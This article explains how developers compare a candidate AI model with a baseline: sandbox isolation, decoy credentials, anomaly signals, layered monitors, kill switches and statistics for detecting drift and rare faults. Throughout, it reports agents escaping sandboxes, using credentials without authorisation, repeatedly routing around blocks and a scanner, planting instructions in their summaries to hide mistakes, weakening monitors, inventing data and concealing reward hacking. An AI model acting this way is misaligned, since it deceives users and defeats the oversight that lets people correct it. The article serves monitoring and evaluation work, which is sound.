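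Finally, the candidate must not be able to alter the logs, or it could conceal what it did. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyer's summary of the practices in the National Law Review, says developers should keep agents away from both logs and monitoring systems. The records should be tamper-resistant and time-stamped, with enough detail to reconstruct each trajectory. After an incident, investigators should also have the tool calls that the system rejected.

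A replay log should also show where each reply came from. If the simulator invented an error message and the candidate then did something drastic, a reviewer needs to know the message was invented. The response may still matter, but the reviewer should ask whether the situation could arise in real use.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the agencies' monitoring advice covers the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which deployed agents act. The article also recommends using logs from the systems that receive an agent's requests, because the agent does not write those logs. In a replay with read-only access, such logs would let the developer check what the simulator requested from each service.

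### Testing the isolation itself

Several leading AI companies said in the summer of 2026 that models had escaped their testing environments, according to CyberScoop reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Developers therefore have to test the sandbox as well as the model.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses and incorrect settings. Before using controls, developers should have both people and AI systems try to defeat them. The agencies recommend using AI systems for this only where an action outside the test's limits could not harm critical systems. *Securing AI testing environments* also recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures, so that operators know they can isolate a system or stop a test.

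Developers can also place decoys where an agent should never go, such as a fake password in a forbidden folder. The password has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it suggests that the agent has crossed a boundary. The US agencies call these decoys "canaries", which are unrelated to canary releases. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also want developers to have shutdown policies for when a monitor stops working or someone tampers with it.

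After an incident, the developer should rebuild the environment from verified copies and confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting any agents. National Law Review describes a further check, in which the developer replays the recorded incident against the strengthened controls to see whether they would have caught it.

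## Which tool and API calls count as anomalous?

In a test of a candidate, a call is anomalous if the task does not explain it. The same command to delete a folder can be routine tidying or a disaster, depending on what the user asked for and what the folder contains. An anomaly is a reason to look more closely, and it may turn out to be harmless. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents, similarly says that a flag means somebody should review the agent's actions, and that the system can both flag legitimate work and miss real problems.

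The baseline helps to show what is normal. If a candidate contacts an outside server in 3% of coding tasks, that is probably not anomalous if the baseline does so in 2.9% of the same tasks and both are downloading the same software. The tasks have to be the same because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes, changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models. However, matching the baseline doesn't make a candidate safe, because the baseline may have faults too, such as deleting customers' records.

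### Seven signals and how to compare them

The developer runs both models on the same tasks, preferably several times per task, and counts the trajectories that contain each signal.

**A call counts as anomalous if it uses a tool or destination the task does not need.** In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model that noticed a missing resource and began connecting to other machines. It reached some of its user's machines and tried other employees' machines without a good reason. The developer can list every tool and destination the baseline uses in repeated runs of each task, then count the tasks in which the candidate uses something not on the list. Checking one more baseline run against the same list shows how often ordinary variation produces something new. A grader still has to judge whether each addition served the task, because a better model may find a better tool.

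Searching for credentials can be anomalous when the task doesn't require them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that an OpenAI model, asked a routine question about earnings in a California county, found an exposed API key and used it without authorisation. Many tasks do require a password or key, so the developer should separate those from the rest. In the remaining tasks, it can compare how often each model looks for or uses a credential. Planting decoy passwords makes the count especially clear.

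A request for wider permissions counts as anomalous. OpenAI's long-running model once started a second coding session with a setting that loosened its restrictions, although the tool it was trying to use would have worked without that setting. The candidate and baseline models should start with the same permissions, and the developer should count requests to the user separately from changes the agent makes on its own. A candidate that asks more often but makes fewer unapproved changes is probably safer than the baseline, even if its total is higher.

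When a machine stopped responding, the same model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out, so it did no damage. The comparison should include attempts that fail or that a safeguard blocks, since avoiding harm through luck or a safeguard is little evidence that the model behaves safely. It should leave out temporary files that the agent created and then deleted. The developer also needs to compare severity, because one lost database matters more than 50 lost drafts.

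**Data sent outside.** For each model, the developer can count the trajectories that send data to a destination the user has not approved, and record how sensitive the data was. An unreleased OpenAI model that had to find the names and identification numbers of large lakes worked out the correct answer, then uploaded the file to the internet so that it could cite a web page. NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that the model did this without asking the user. A small comparison may miss such rare events.

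**Many retries after a refusal.** During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. It tried to post them on a public website, and the sandbox blocked it. Earlier models had stopped at this point, but this one kept trying for about an hour and succeeded. To detect this behavior, the developer should measure how often the agent tries to get the same result another way after a refusal, and how many attempts it makes. If the developer counted retries per task instead, a candidate could seem more persistent simply because it makes more calls and meets more refusals. Retrying after a brief network failure is normal, so the developer should count those cases separately from explicit denials.

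**A report that does not match the logged calls is anomalous.** In the California case, the model that used the exposed key failed to find the earnings figures, invented some, and presented them as data from the source the user had requested. The developer can check each factual claim in an agent's report against the log and compare the share of unsupported claims, since comparing the number per report would penalise a candidate that writes longer reports. Ordinary code can catch a claim to have run tests when the log contains no test command, but subtler cases need a grader.

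The California trajectory contains two of these signals, so adding the seven counts would count it twice. The developer should also report how many trajectories contain at least one signal.

### Single calls and whole trajectories

Many safety controls apply to one call at a time. A rule might allow the agent to read files, block connections to servers outside an approved list, and require the user's consent for deletions. Such rules run quickly, take little compute, and can stop an action before it happens. Their weakness is that each decision is based only on the call itself, not on the reason for it or the steps before it.

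Suppose an employee asks an agent to make a sales chart for a public talk. The agent reads the customer database, which it has permission to do, copies some rows into a temporary file, and uploads the file to a chart-making website on the company's approved list. The agent has broken no rule, but customers' names are now on an outside company's server, and nobody agreed to send them there.

OpenAI encountered a more deliberate version of this when its long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had to solve. A security scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a credential. The model then took a series of steps that the scanner did not recognise, and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner. The reasoning and the full sequence of steps would give a reviewer strong evidence of that purpose, much more than checking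 each command separately would.

In trajectory review, a person or a model considers what outcome the whole sequence of calls is leading to, and whether the user asked for it. This matters more as tasks get longer. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long runs, so an agent may break a rule that its user set hours earlier. In the case of the public post, the benchmark's own instructions were for participants to publish their results on that website, so the call was wrong only because the user had said to use Slack.

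Rules on tool calls also cannot catch instructions that an agent inserts in its own summaries, because writing a summary is not a tool call. An agent on a long task summarises its earlier work because its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. The contents of a summary can affect every call that follows. OpenAI identified 27 summaries in which an unreleased research model had inserted unrelated instructions, according to Financial Express. During the training of the GPT-5.6 models, several instances had also put instructions in their summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user.

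Context can also clear an agent of suspicion. A command to delete a folder of 3,000 files looks dangerous on its own, but not to a reviewer who knows the agent created the folder ten minutes earlier.

After pausing internal use of its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the model's whole trajectory and can halt a session. It tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. The company gave no counts and noted that the model might not repeat the same action in a replay.

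The missed actions included three of the examples above: the connections to other machines, the session with loosened restrictions, and the command to end every process. A simple rule could have caught that last command before it ran, which is a good reason to keep rules on single calls even when a capable model reviews the whole trajectory.

### How often Anthropic's monitors found such behaviour

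Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists how often anomalies appeared in monitored completions (single outputs from the model) during internal use. Attempts to bypass a restriction appeared in under 0.01% of them, and unauthorised data transfers in under 0.0002%.

During training, monitoring flagged access escalation in about 0.2% of episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt at a training task. Access escalation means that the model sought or gained wider access than its task provided.

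The figures cover different behaviours and use different units, so they don't show that the model misbehaved at least 20 times as often in training. An agent's episode can contain many completions. If each episode had 100 completions, and each completion had an independent 0.002% chance of containing an escalation, about 0.2% of episodes would contain one. A rate of 0.002% per completion is well below the 0.01% ceiling that Anthropic gives for bypass attempts in internal use.

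Anomaly rates also depend on the setting. Training includes earlier versions of the model, whose behaviour the developer is still trying to improve, and its tasks may differ from employees' work. Training rates are therefore most useful for comparing one checkpoint with the next. OpenAI tracks its monitors' flags across training steps to spot new behaviours or regressions and to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

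A low rate can still matter at scale. The imaginary assistant's flaw affected one in 10,000 responses, which produced 1,000 false statements a day. If a model made that many bypass attempts, their severity would determine whether they were an irritation or a reason to withdraw the model.

### Why most first alerts are false

Because serious misbehaviour is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose agents make a million calls, of which 100 are bad. A detector that flags 90% of the bad calls (90% recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones would produce 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

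- True alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is about 8% (90 of about 1,090). A person who checked every alert would examine roughly 11 harmless calls for each bad one.

False alerts can also hide a difference between two models. If the candidate made 200 bad calls where the baseline made 100, the detector would flag about 1,180 of the candidate's calls and 1,090 of the baseline's. The candidate would have only 8% more alerts despite making twice as many bad calls. The developer should therefore compare confirmed cases, or at least estimate each model's false-alarm rate, because a candidate that works in an unfamiliar but harmless way could set off more false alerts than the baseline.

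A second layer of review can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose a reviewer model receives the 1,090 alerts, with the user's request and the agent's recent work, and keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. An investigating agent then examines the remaining alerts in detail and keeps 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones.

| After this stage | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
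|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Reviewer model | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Investigating agent | 77 | 5 | 94% |

People now have 82 cases to examine instead of 1,090, but the system finds 77 of the 100 bad calls instead of 90, because each layer dismisses some real problems. It makes sense to set the first layer to flag too much, because later layers can discard false alerts but cannot recover cases they never receive.

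The calculation also assumes that each layer can correct the mistakes of the one before. If a nightly backup looks like data theft to both the detector and the reviewer, the second check adds little. A later layer helps most when it has information the earlier ones lacked, such as the user's original instructions or a network log.

Context can also help at the first stage. Suppose 20,000 of the million calls send data to a destination the task does not obviously need, and these include 80 of the 100 bad calls. In this group, one call in 250 is bad, compared with one in 10,000 overall. The same detector would produce 72 true alerts and about 20 false ones, a precision of 78%. But the developer would still need another way to find the 20 bad calls outside the group.

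### OpenAI's monitoring in March and October

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor received everything the coding agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. It detected agents disguising commands, trying to upload files to the public internet, and using other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. OpenAI had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming, and concluded that its models were too eager to work around obstacles to a user's goal.

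The monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, and some they had not. This was useful evidence that it could catch visible misbehaviour, but a poor test of whether it could catch an agent that was trying to hide. A model used as a monitor might also judge a copy of itself too leniently. A researcher on the project replied that OpenAI ran several monitors on each trajectory, including older models.

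By October, OpenAI had a system with more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. Each stage generally handles fewer cases than the last and uses more computing power on them.

The probes are small classifiers that score the model's internal activity for signs of concerning behaviour. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company tuned them to catch as many cases as possible, and was still assessing whether they could detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The company therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes do not flag. If the probes missed 40 bad trajectories, this sample would contain about two of them on average. That would help OpenAI estimate what the probes miss, but most of the missed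 cases would still not reach the reviewer.

The reviewer model examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the reviewer checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Internal Codex traffic and OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

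If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read transcripts from before and after the agent under review summarised its work, and examine the evidence by running code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents that may need immediate action and another for behaviour that deserves further research. The second can be useful for testing a candidate even when nothing urgent has happened, because it may find a new kind of misbehaviour.

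For sensitive work, including internal coding and evaluations, another automated stage compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents. This independent information can correct an earlier layer's mistake. For example, if an agent reports that it sent nothing outside, this stage can check that claim against the network logs. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. For work that doesn't go through this stage, the earlier security investigator can alert people directly.

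The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitoring system covers all internal Codex traffic, and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the claim to all internal deployments that use tools.

Monitoring can change how a model behaves if the developer uses the results in training. OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their rewards while omitting the evidence from their written reasoning. If training lowered the reward whenever a monitor raised an alert, the next checkpoint might learn to conceal its misconduct. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when one of its misalignment monitors flags a training example. A developer that penalises flagged behaviour should be cautious about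 a candidate with fewer flags than the baseline, because the candidate may only be better at hiding its misconduct.

### How quickly an alert reaches a person

In March, OpenAI sent the more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a stricter policy in August. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggested that an agent had crossed a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. By October, the highest-priority alerts typically reached the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, according to NDTV Profit.

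These times start when the system first flags a concern, so they exclude any delay in detecting the problem. For Codex and the most advanced training runs, the reviewer model runs when an agent finishes a turn or summarises its work. An agent can do a lot in one long turn, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

Two other results measure the time from when an agent crosses a boundary. For the first, OpenAI ran the new monitors on a replay of recorded activity from the July incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene.

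This result probably overstates how well the system would handle a new incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in the July incident when it strengthened its monitoring. Diario TI also notes that the misalignment monitors were not running in the evaluations where the incident began. The test therefore reflects the benefit of having any such monitoring as well as the quality of the new system, so it does not show how much of the 30-hour lead came from the improvements.

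The second result comes from a live training run in September, when a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is stronger evidence because OpenAI did not know in advance what the model would do, but it is only one case, and records like this would not include a breach that the monitors missed.

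A command that takes two seconds can finish before even a fast alert arrives. OpenAI warns customers that an agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action. Irreversible actions therefore need a rule that blocks them or requires a person's approval first. Unlike its internal system, OpenAI's monitoring of customers' agents does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's own reviewers.

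Reuters reported in October that agents had weakened parts of OpenAI's monitoring during ordinary coding tasks, so both monitoring and the means of stopping an agent should be outside the agent's reach. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service through which OpenAI can stop any research job within 35 seconds of the decision. The software that runs the model has to get permission from this service before it produces a response, and a monitor can trigger the stop. For research on the most advanced models, all requests fail if the service breaks down or an attacker disables it, so an agent could not keep working by disabling it.

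## How can a shift in outputs be told apart from noise?

In the earlier example of a replay with 40,000 prefixes, the grader flagged 5 of the candidate's responses and 2 of the baseline's. If both models had the same true rate, the seven flags would split at least this unevenly 45% of the time, so a developer who rejected the candidate on this evidence might be reacting to chance. To interpret any difference, the developer first needs to know how much the results vary when the model stays the same.

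### Why one model gives different answers

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The serving software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. One different token can change the rest of the response, and an agent that starts with a different command may follow a different approach for its next hundred calls.

A model's next-token probabilities can vary even when the input stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that these probabilities fluctuated around their averages. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different processors.

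The fair control is to rerun the baseline on the same prefixes in the same sandbox, instead of using its logged answers from the live product, because differences in serving software alone can change outputs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that copies of the same model can differ considerably in their outputs, even when a reputable company serves them.

A second rerun of the baseline is also useful, because the difference between the two reruns shows how much variation to expect from chance.

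| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Baseline rerun and second baseline rerun | Chance |
| Candidate and baseline rerun | The new weights, if the difference exceeds chance |
| Baseline rerun and baseline's logged answers | A mismatch between the sandbox and the live product |

The control cannot remove errors that affect one model more than the other, such as those caused by a poorly simulated tool that only the candidate uses often.

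### What to compare

Graded rates of misbehaviour matter most, but simpler measurements can reveal changes that nobody wrote a grader for. The developer can compare how often each model refuses, how long its responses are, how it formats them, and which tools it calls. Ordinary code can measure most of these cheaply. For example, a comparison of word frequencies might have revealed the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models.

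Averages can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose each model refuses 50 of the same 1,000 requests, but they refuse different ones. The refusal rate is 5% for both, although 100 users would get a different outcome. *RADE* (2026) proposes a drift rate that captures this:

drift = share of requests for which the two versions choose different types of outcome

The drift rate is the share of requests for which the new checkpoint gives a different type of response from the baseline. The types might be answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If the drift rate is 10% and two runs of the baseline differ on 3% of requests, chance probably explains about 3 of the 10 percentage points. The drift rate cannot detect a change in the content of an answer, so *RADE* recommends pairing it with a check of correctness.

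To learn how the content has changed, the developer can have another language model compare the two sets of responses and describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as a method based on models' internal features, and typically described more abstract differences in behaviour. The developer can treat these descriptions as leads and build graders to count how often each difference appears in the two sets.

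### Testing whether two sets of text differ

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies this idea to whole responses to help customers find out whether a company serving an open model has altered it, for instance by storing the weights less precisely to save money.

One test collects about 10 responses to each of 25 prompts from each of two sources, cutting each response off at 50 tokens. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, software counts the positions at which the tokens match. If both sources serve the same model, responses from different sources should match at about as many positions as responses from the same source. If responses match at 20 positions on average within each source but at only 12 between sources, the models probably differ.

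A permutation test can show whether a gap of that size could be due to chance. The software mixes all the responses, divides them at random into two new sets, and recalculates the gap, repeating this many times. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the gaps from random divisions, the developer can conclude that the sources differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

In simulations, a test by Gao and colleagues detected typical alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%. They also found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models produced a different distribution of text from the original weights. After they trained a model further on computer code, the test could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs, so training on one subject can affect outputs on an unrelated one.

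Chauvin and colleagues made the comparison much cheaper by using the probabilities instead of the text. They send "x" to each system about ten times, request one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The test statistic is the average difference between the two systems:

S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

Here a₁(i) and a₂(i) are the average log probabilities of token i in the two systems, and n is the number of tokens. A permutation test again shows whether S is larger than chance would produce. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the model, was harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues estimated that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao's test.

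This sensitivity is of little use for testing a candidate, because the developer already knows that the weights are different, and a test that can detect one training step will almost always confirm it. Developers also can't use Chauvin's method to tell what changed or whether it matters.

Equality tests are more useful for checking the controls. The developer can compare the baseline in the sandbox with the baseline in the live product, since both should have the same weights. If the test detects a difference, the developer should look for a mismatch in the serving software before relying on the replay. A pass is weaker evidence, because *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that Gao's test usually failed to detect less precise versions of small models.

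A developer that controls both systems can also fix the random numbers used to choose tokens, so that chance in token choice no longer explains a difference between the baseline's two sets of answers. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this approach with tests that compare whole distributions.

### How many responses the comparison needs

For a rare misbehaviour, the sample usually has to be much larger than for a change in style. If the two models' true rates are p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of turns needed from each is:

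n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting errors in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Rates to tell apart, per 100,000 turns | Turns needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 235,000 |
| 10 and 15 | 785,000 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.35 million |

A doubling from 10 to 20 is therefore slightly too small to detect reliably with 200,000 turns. Williams and colleagues sampled roughly that many conversations from each of three earlier deployments. The formula also assumes that turns are independent, so the developer needs more turns if many come from the same few conversations.

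Finding no cases at all still leaves room for a problem. If a fault has rate p, the chance of missing it in N turns is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5% gives a simple upper limit:

p ≈ 3 ÷ N

After 100,000 responses without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. The imaginary assistant, which gives 10 million responses a day, could still fail up to about 300 times a day.

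Discovering an unknown fault usually takes more than one example. When Williams and colleagues planned their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic, they assumed that it would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least 10 times, and that there would be at most 10 new kinds. They accepted a 5% overall risk that a fault above their threshold would appear too rarely to be found, or 0.5% for each kind.

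With about 700,000 turns, the threshold came to 2.86 per 100,000:

- Expected number of cases: 700,000 × 0.0000286 ≈ 20
- Chance of fewer than 10 cases: about 0.5%

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that 10 examples are enough. The main evidence that the audit was sensitive was that it could find calculator hacking in retrospect, and calculator hacking was fairly common. Even if the assumption is correct, a fault just below the threshold could occur about 280 times a day in the imaginary assistant.

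For much rarer faults, replay is mostly a matter of luck. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of a million is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs in one in 10 million conversations, the developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. But a service with 10 million conversations a day would produce one such failure daily, on average.

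### Checking the results as they arrive

These calculations assume that the developer chooses the sample size in advance and tests once. In practice, engineers watch results arrive and want to stop a bad candidate early. With an ordinary test, each extra look at the results raises the probability of a false alarm.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied a standard test with a nominal 5% error rate after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

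Sequential tests solve this problem, and one way to build them is to treat evidence as winnings in a fair betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets on which model, the candidate or the baseline, will produce the next flagged response. The two models answer equal numbers of prefixes, so if both are flagged at the same rate, each is equally likely to produce the next flag. The gambler always stakes a third of the current total on the candidate, so the total grows by a third if the candidate is flagged next and shrinks by a third if the baseline is.

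If the models are equally good, the gambler cannot expect to make money. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to one in 20. The developer can therefore check the total after every flag and stop once it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Larger regressions take fewer turns to detect. If the baseline's rate is 10 flags per 100,000 turns and the candidate's is 50, the gambler typically needs about 17 flags, or about 29,000 turns from each model. If the candidate's rate is only 20, the gambler needs about 53 flags, or 177,000 turns from each model.

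Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a more flexible version. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program gives each answer a number, such as its toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, places the bet. After each prompt, the winnings change by this factor:

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) ÷ e^ε

The scores of the two answers are b and b′, and φ is the network's function. The tolerance, ε, works like a fee on each bet, so the gambler profits only when the difference is larger than the developer agreed to accept.

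Richter and colleagues trained three models to lose their safety behaviour and saved ten checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected almost 80% of changes even in the checkpoints closest to the original. When they ran the same model twice with different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Richter and colleagues also used the model's own variation to set a tolerance. They measured how much its toxicity scores shifted when they changed only the sampling settings, then tested for larger shifts. A developer could similarly base a tolerance on the difference between two reruns of the baseline. However, the test was not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden instruction that activates on one unusual phrase.

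A successor, *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), reduces human labelling. Two models that give the same answer must be equally right or wrong, so people need to check only the cases in which the answers differ. If the models disagree rarely enough, the developer can approve the update without any labels, which happened for 56% of the harmless updates in Balachandran's experiments. When labels were necessary, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling at random.

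Balachandran's guarantee covers tasks with definite answers, such as sorting messages into categories, but not open-ended responses that another model has to judge. Two chatbot answers almost always differ in wording, so the saving would largely disappear in an ordinary replay.

### Looking for faults too rare to sample

One way to extend the search beyond what appears in ordinary replay, suggested by Williams and colleagues, is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, but only within an identifiable 1% of traffic. Its rate there is one in 100,000, so a million conversations from that group should contain about ten cases. Dividing the measured rate by 100 gives the rate across all traffic. The method fails if the developer chooses the wrong 1%.

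**Extrapolation** uses near misses to estimate what will happen at a larger scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test request will produce a bad response, even if none has appeared. They estimate this by sampling many responses or, in some cases, calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities. They then look at how the highest probabilities increase as the number of requests grows.

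For example, suppose the riskiest request in a typical hundred has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in a typical thousand has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 requests and −1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of those 100,000 requests would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

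Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the test. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is precise enough to warn a developer about a serious problem, but not to compare two similar candidates. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten requests are in the sample, and the researchers assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as those in the test.

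**Weighted sampling**, also called importance sampling, makes rare responses more common and then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. It then weights each response by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the altered copy's probability.

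Suppose 50 of 500 responses from the altered copy are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them. Each counts as one-thousandth of a case, so the estimated harmful rate for the original is 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with the ordinary method.

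Their results also show why one response per prompt can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Another comparison reversed the ranking of two models, with one looking safer after a single attempt but less safe after many.

The method works only if the altered copy misbehaves in the same ways as the original. It also estimates the risk only for a particular prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude. The developer still needs a representative set of prompts to forecast how often the model will misbehave in real use.

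**Amplification** is especially suited to comparing a candidate with its baseline. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in August 2025 by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a way to exaggerate what training has changed. At each step, the software compares the scores that the old and new models give to every possible token, then pushes the new model's scores further in the direction they moved.

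If training raised the probability of a harmful first word from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, repeating the same shift would raise it to roughly one in 100. The developer would then need far fewer samples to see the harmful response. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies differences this way to find behaviours that fine-tuning introduced.

An amplified response is only a lead, because the real candidate might produce it once in a thousand conversations or practically never. The developer has to estimate its rate by another method, such as weighted sampling. Amplification also emphasises what training changed, so it is poor at finding faults the baseline already had.

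### When the grader is wrong

A grader's false flags, like false alerts about tool calls, can hide a difference between two models, so the comparison needs a larger sample. Suppose the grader catches 90% of real cases but also flags 10 harmless responses in every 100,000. True rates of 10 and 20 per 100,000 would then appear as 19 and 28, and the number of turns needed from each model would rise from 235,000 to about 455,000.

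A larger sample can compensate for grading errors that affect both models equally, but not for a grader that treats the models differently. If the candidate writes longer explanations and the grader mistakes some of them for evasion, more data will make the false difference look more certain. People therefore need to check a sample of the grader's decisions for each model, including responses it did not flag.

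In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) combine a grader with human labels to decide whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither. The grader predicts the result for every prompt, and people label selected prompts one at a time. The estimate is the grader's average prediction plus a correction based on how far the human labels differ from the grader's predictions. Labelling stops when the evidence is strong enough for one of the three verdicts.

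A common way to choose which prompts people label is to focus on those where the grader is uncertain. But if people rarely check the confident cases, one confident mistake could greatly change the estimate, so a sequential test has to remain conservative. In simulations, this approach needed more labels as the grader's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues needed fewer labels by also checking confident predictions in proportion to how wrong they could be. Their work measured accuracy, not misbehaviour, but it gives a good reason to keep checking a grader that appears nearly perfect.

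The grader can also change if a supplier updates the model it runs on. Li's solution is to have the grader repeatedly score a fixed set of examples with human labels. The examples never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the grader.

In Li's experiments, this method correctly identified a change in the grader's version in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the grader stricter instructions, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. In a replay, the developer can avoid most of the problem by grading both models at the same time. The fixed examples matter more when the developer compares a forecast with real traffic weeks later.

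### Testing many categories at once

With 20 categories of misbehaviour and a 5% error rate for each, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the categories are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which gives each category a rate of 0.25%. Williams and colleagues used the same idea when they divided their 5% risk among ten possible new faults.

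Under the stricter standard, telling a rate of 10 per 100,000 from one of 20 would take about 448,000 turns from each model instead of 235,000. A cheaper option is to treat the first round as a screen and retest the flagged categories on new conversations. If nothing has changed, 20 tests at 5% will flag one category on average. The retest can't reuse the original sample, because the same lucky or unlucky cases would still be in it.

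Dividing the traffic by topic or language adds more tests, but leaving it undivided can hide a serious problem. Li simulated a mild decline in quality in only one topic. Testing the combined traffic never detected the decline at any sampling rate Li tried, but testing each topic separately did. The best compromise is to choose a few important groups before looking at the results.

### A clear difference may be harmless

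With enough data, almost any change becomes statistically significant. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 300 words, 200,000 responses per model are enough to detect a difference of three words, which no user would notice. The developer should therefore decide in advance how large a change would matter, and report both the size of each difference and its statistical significance.

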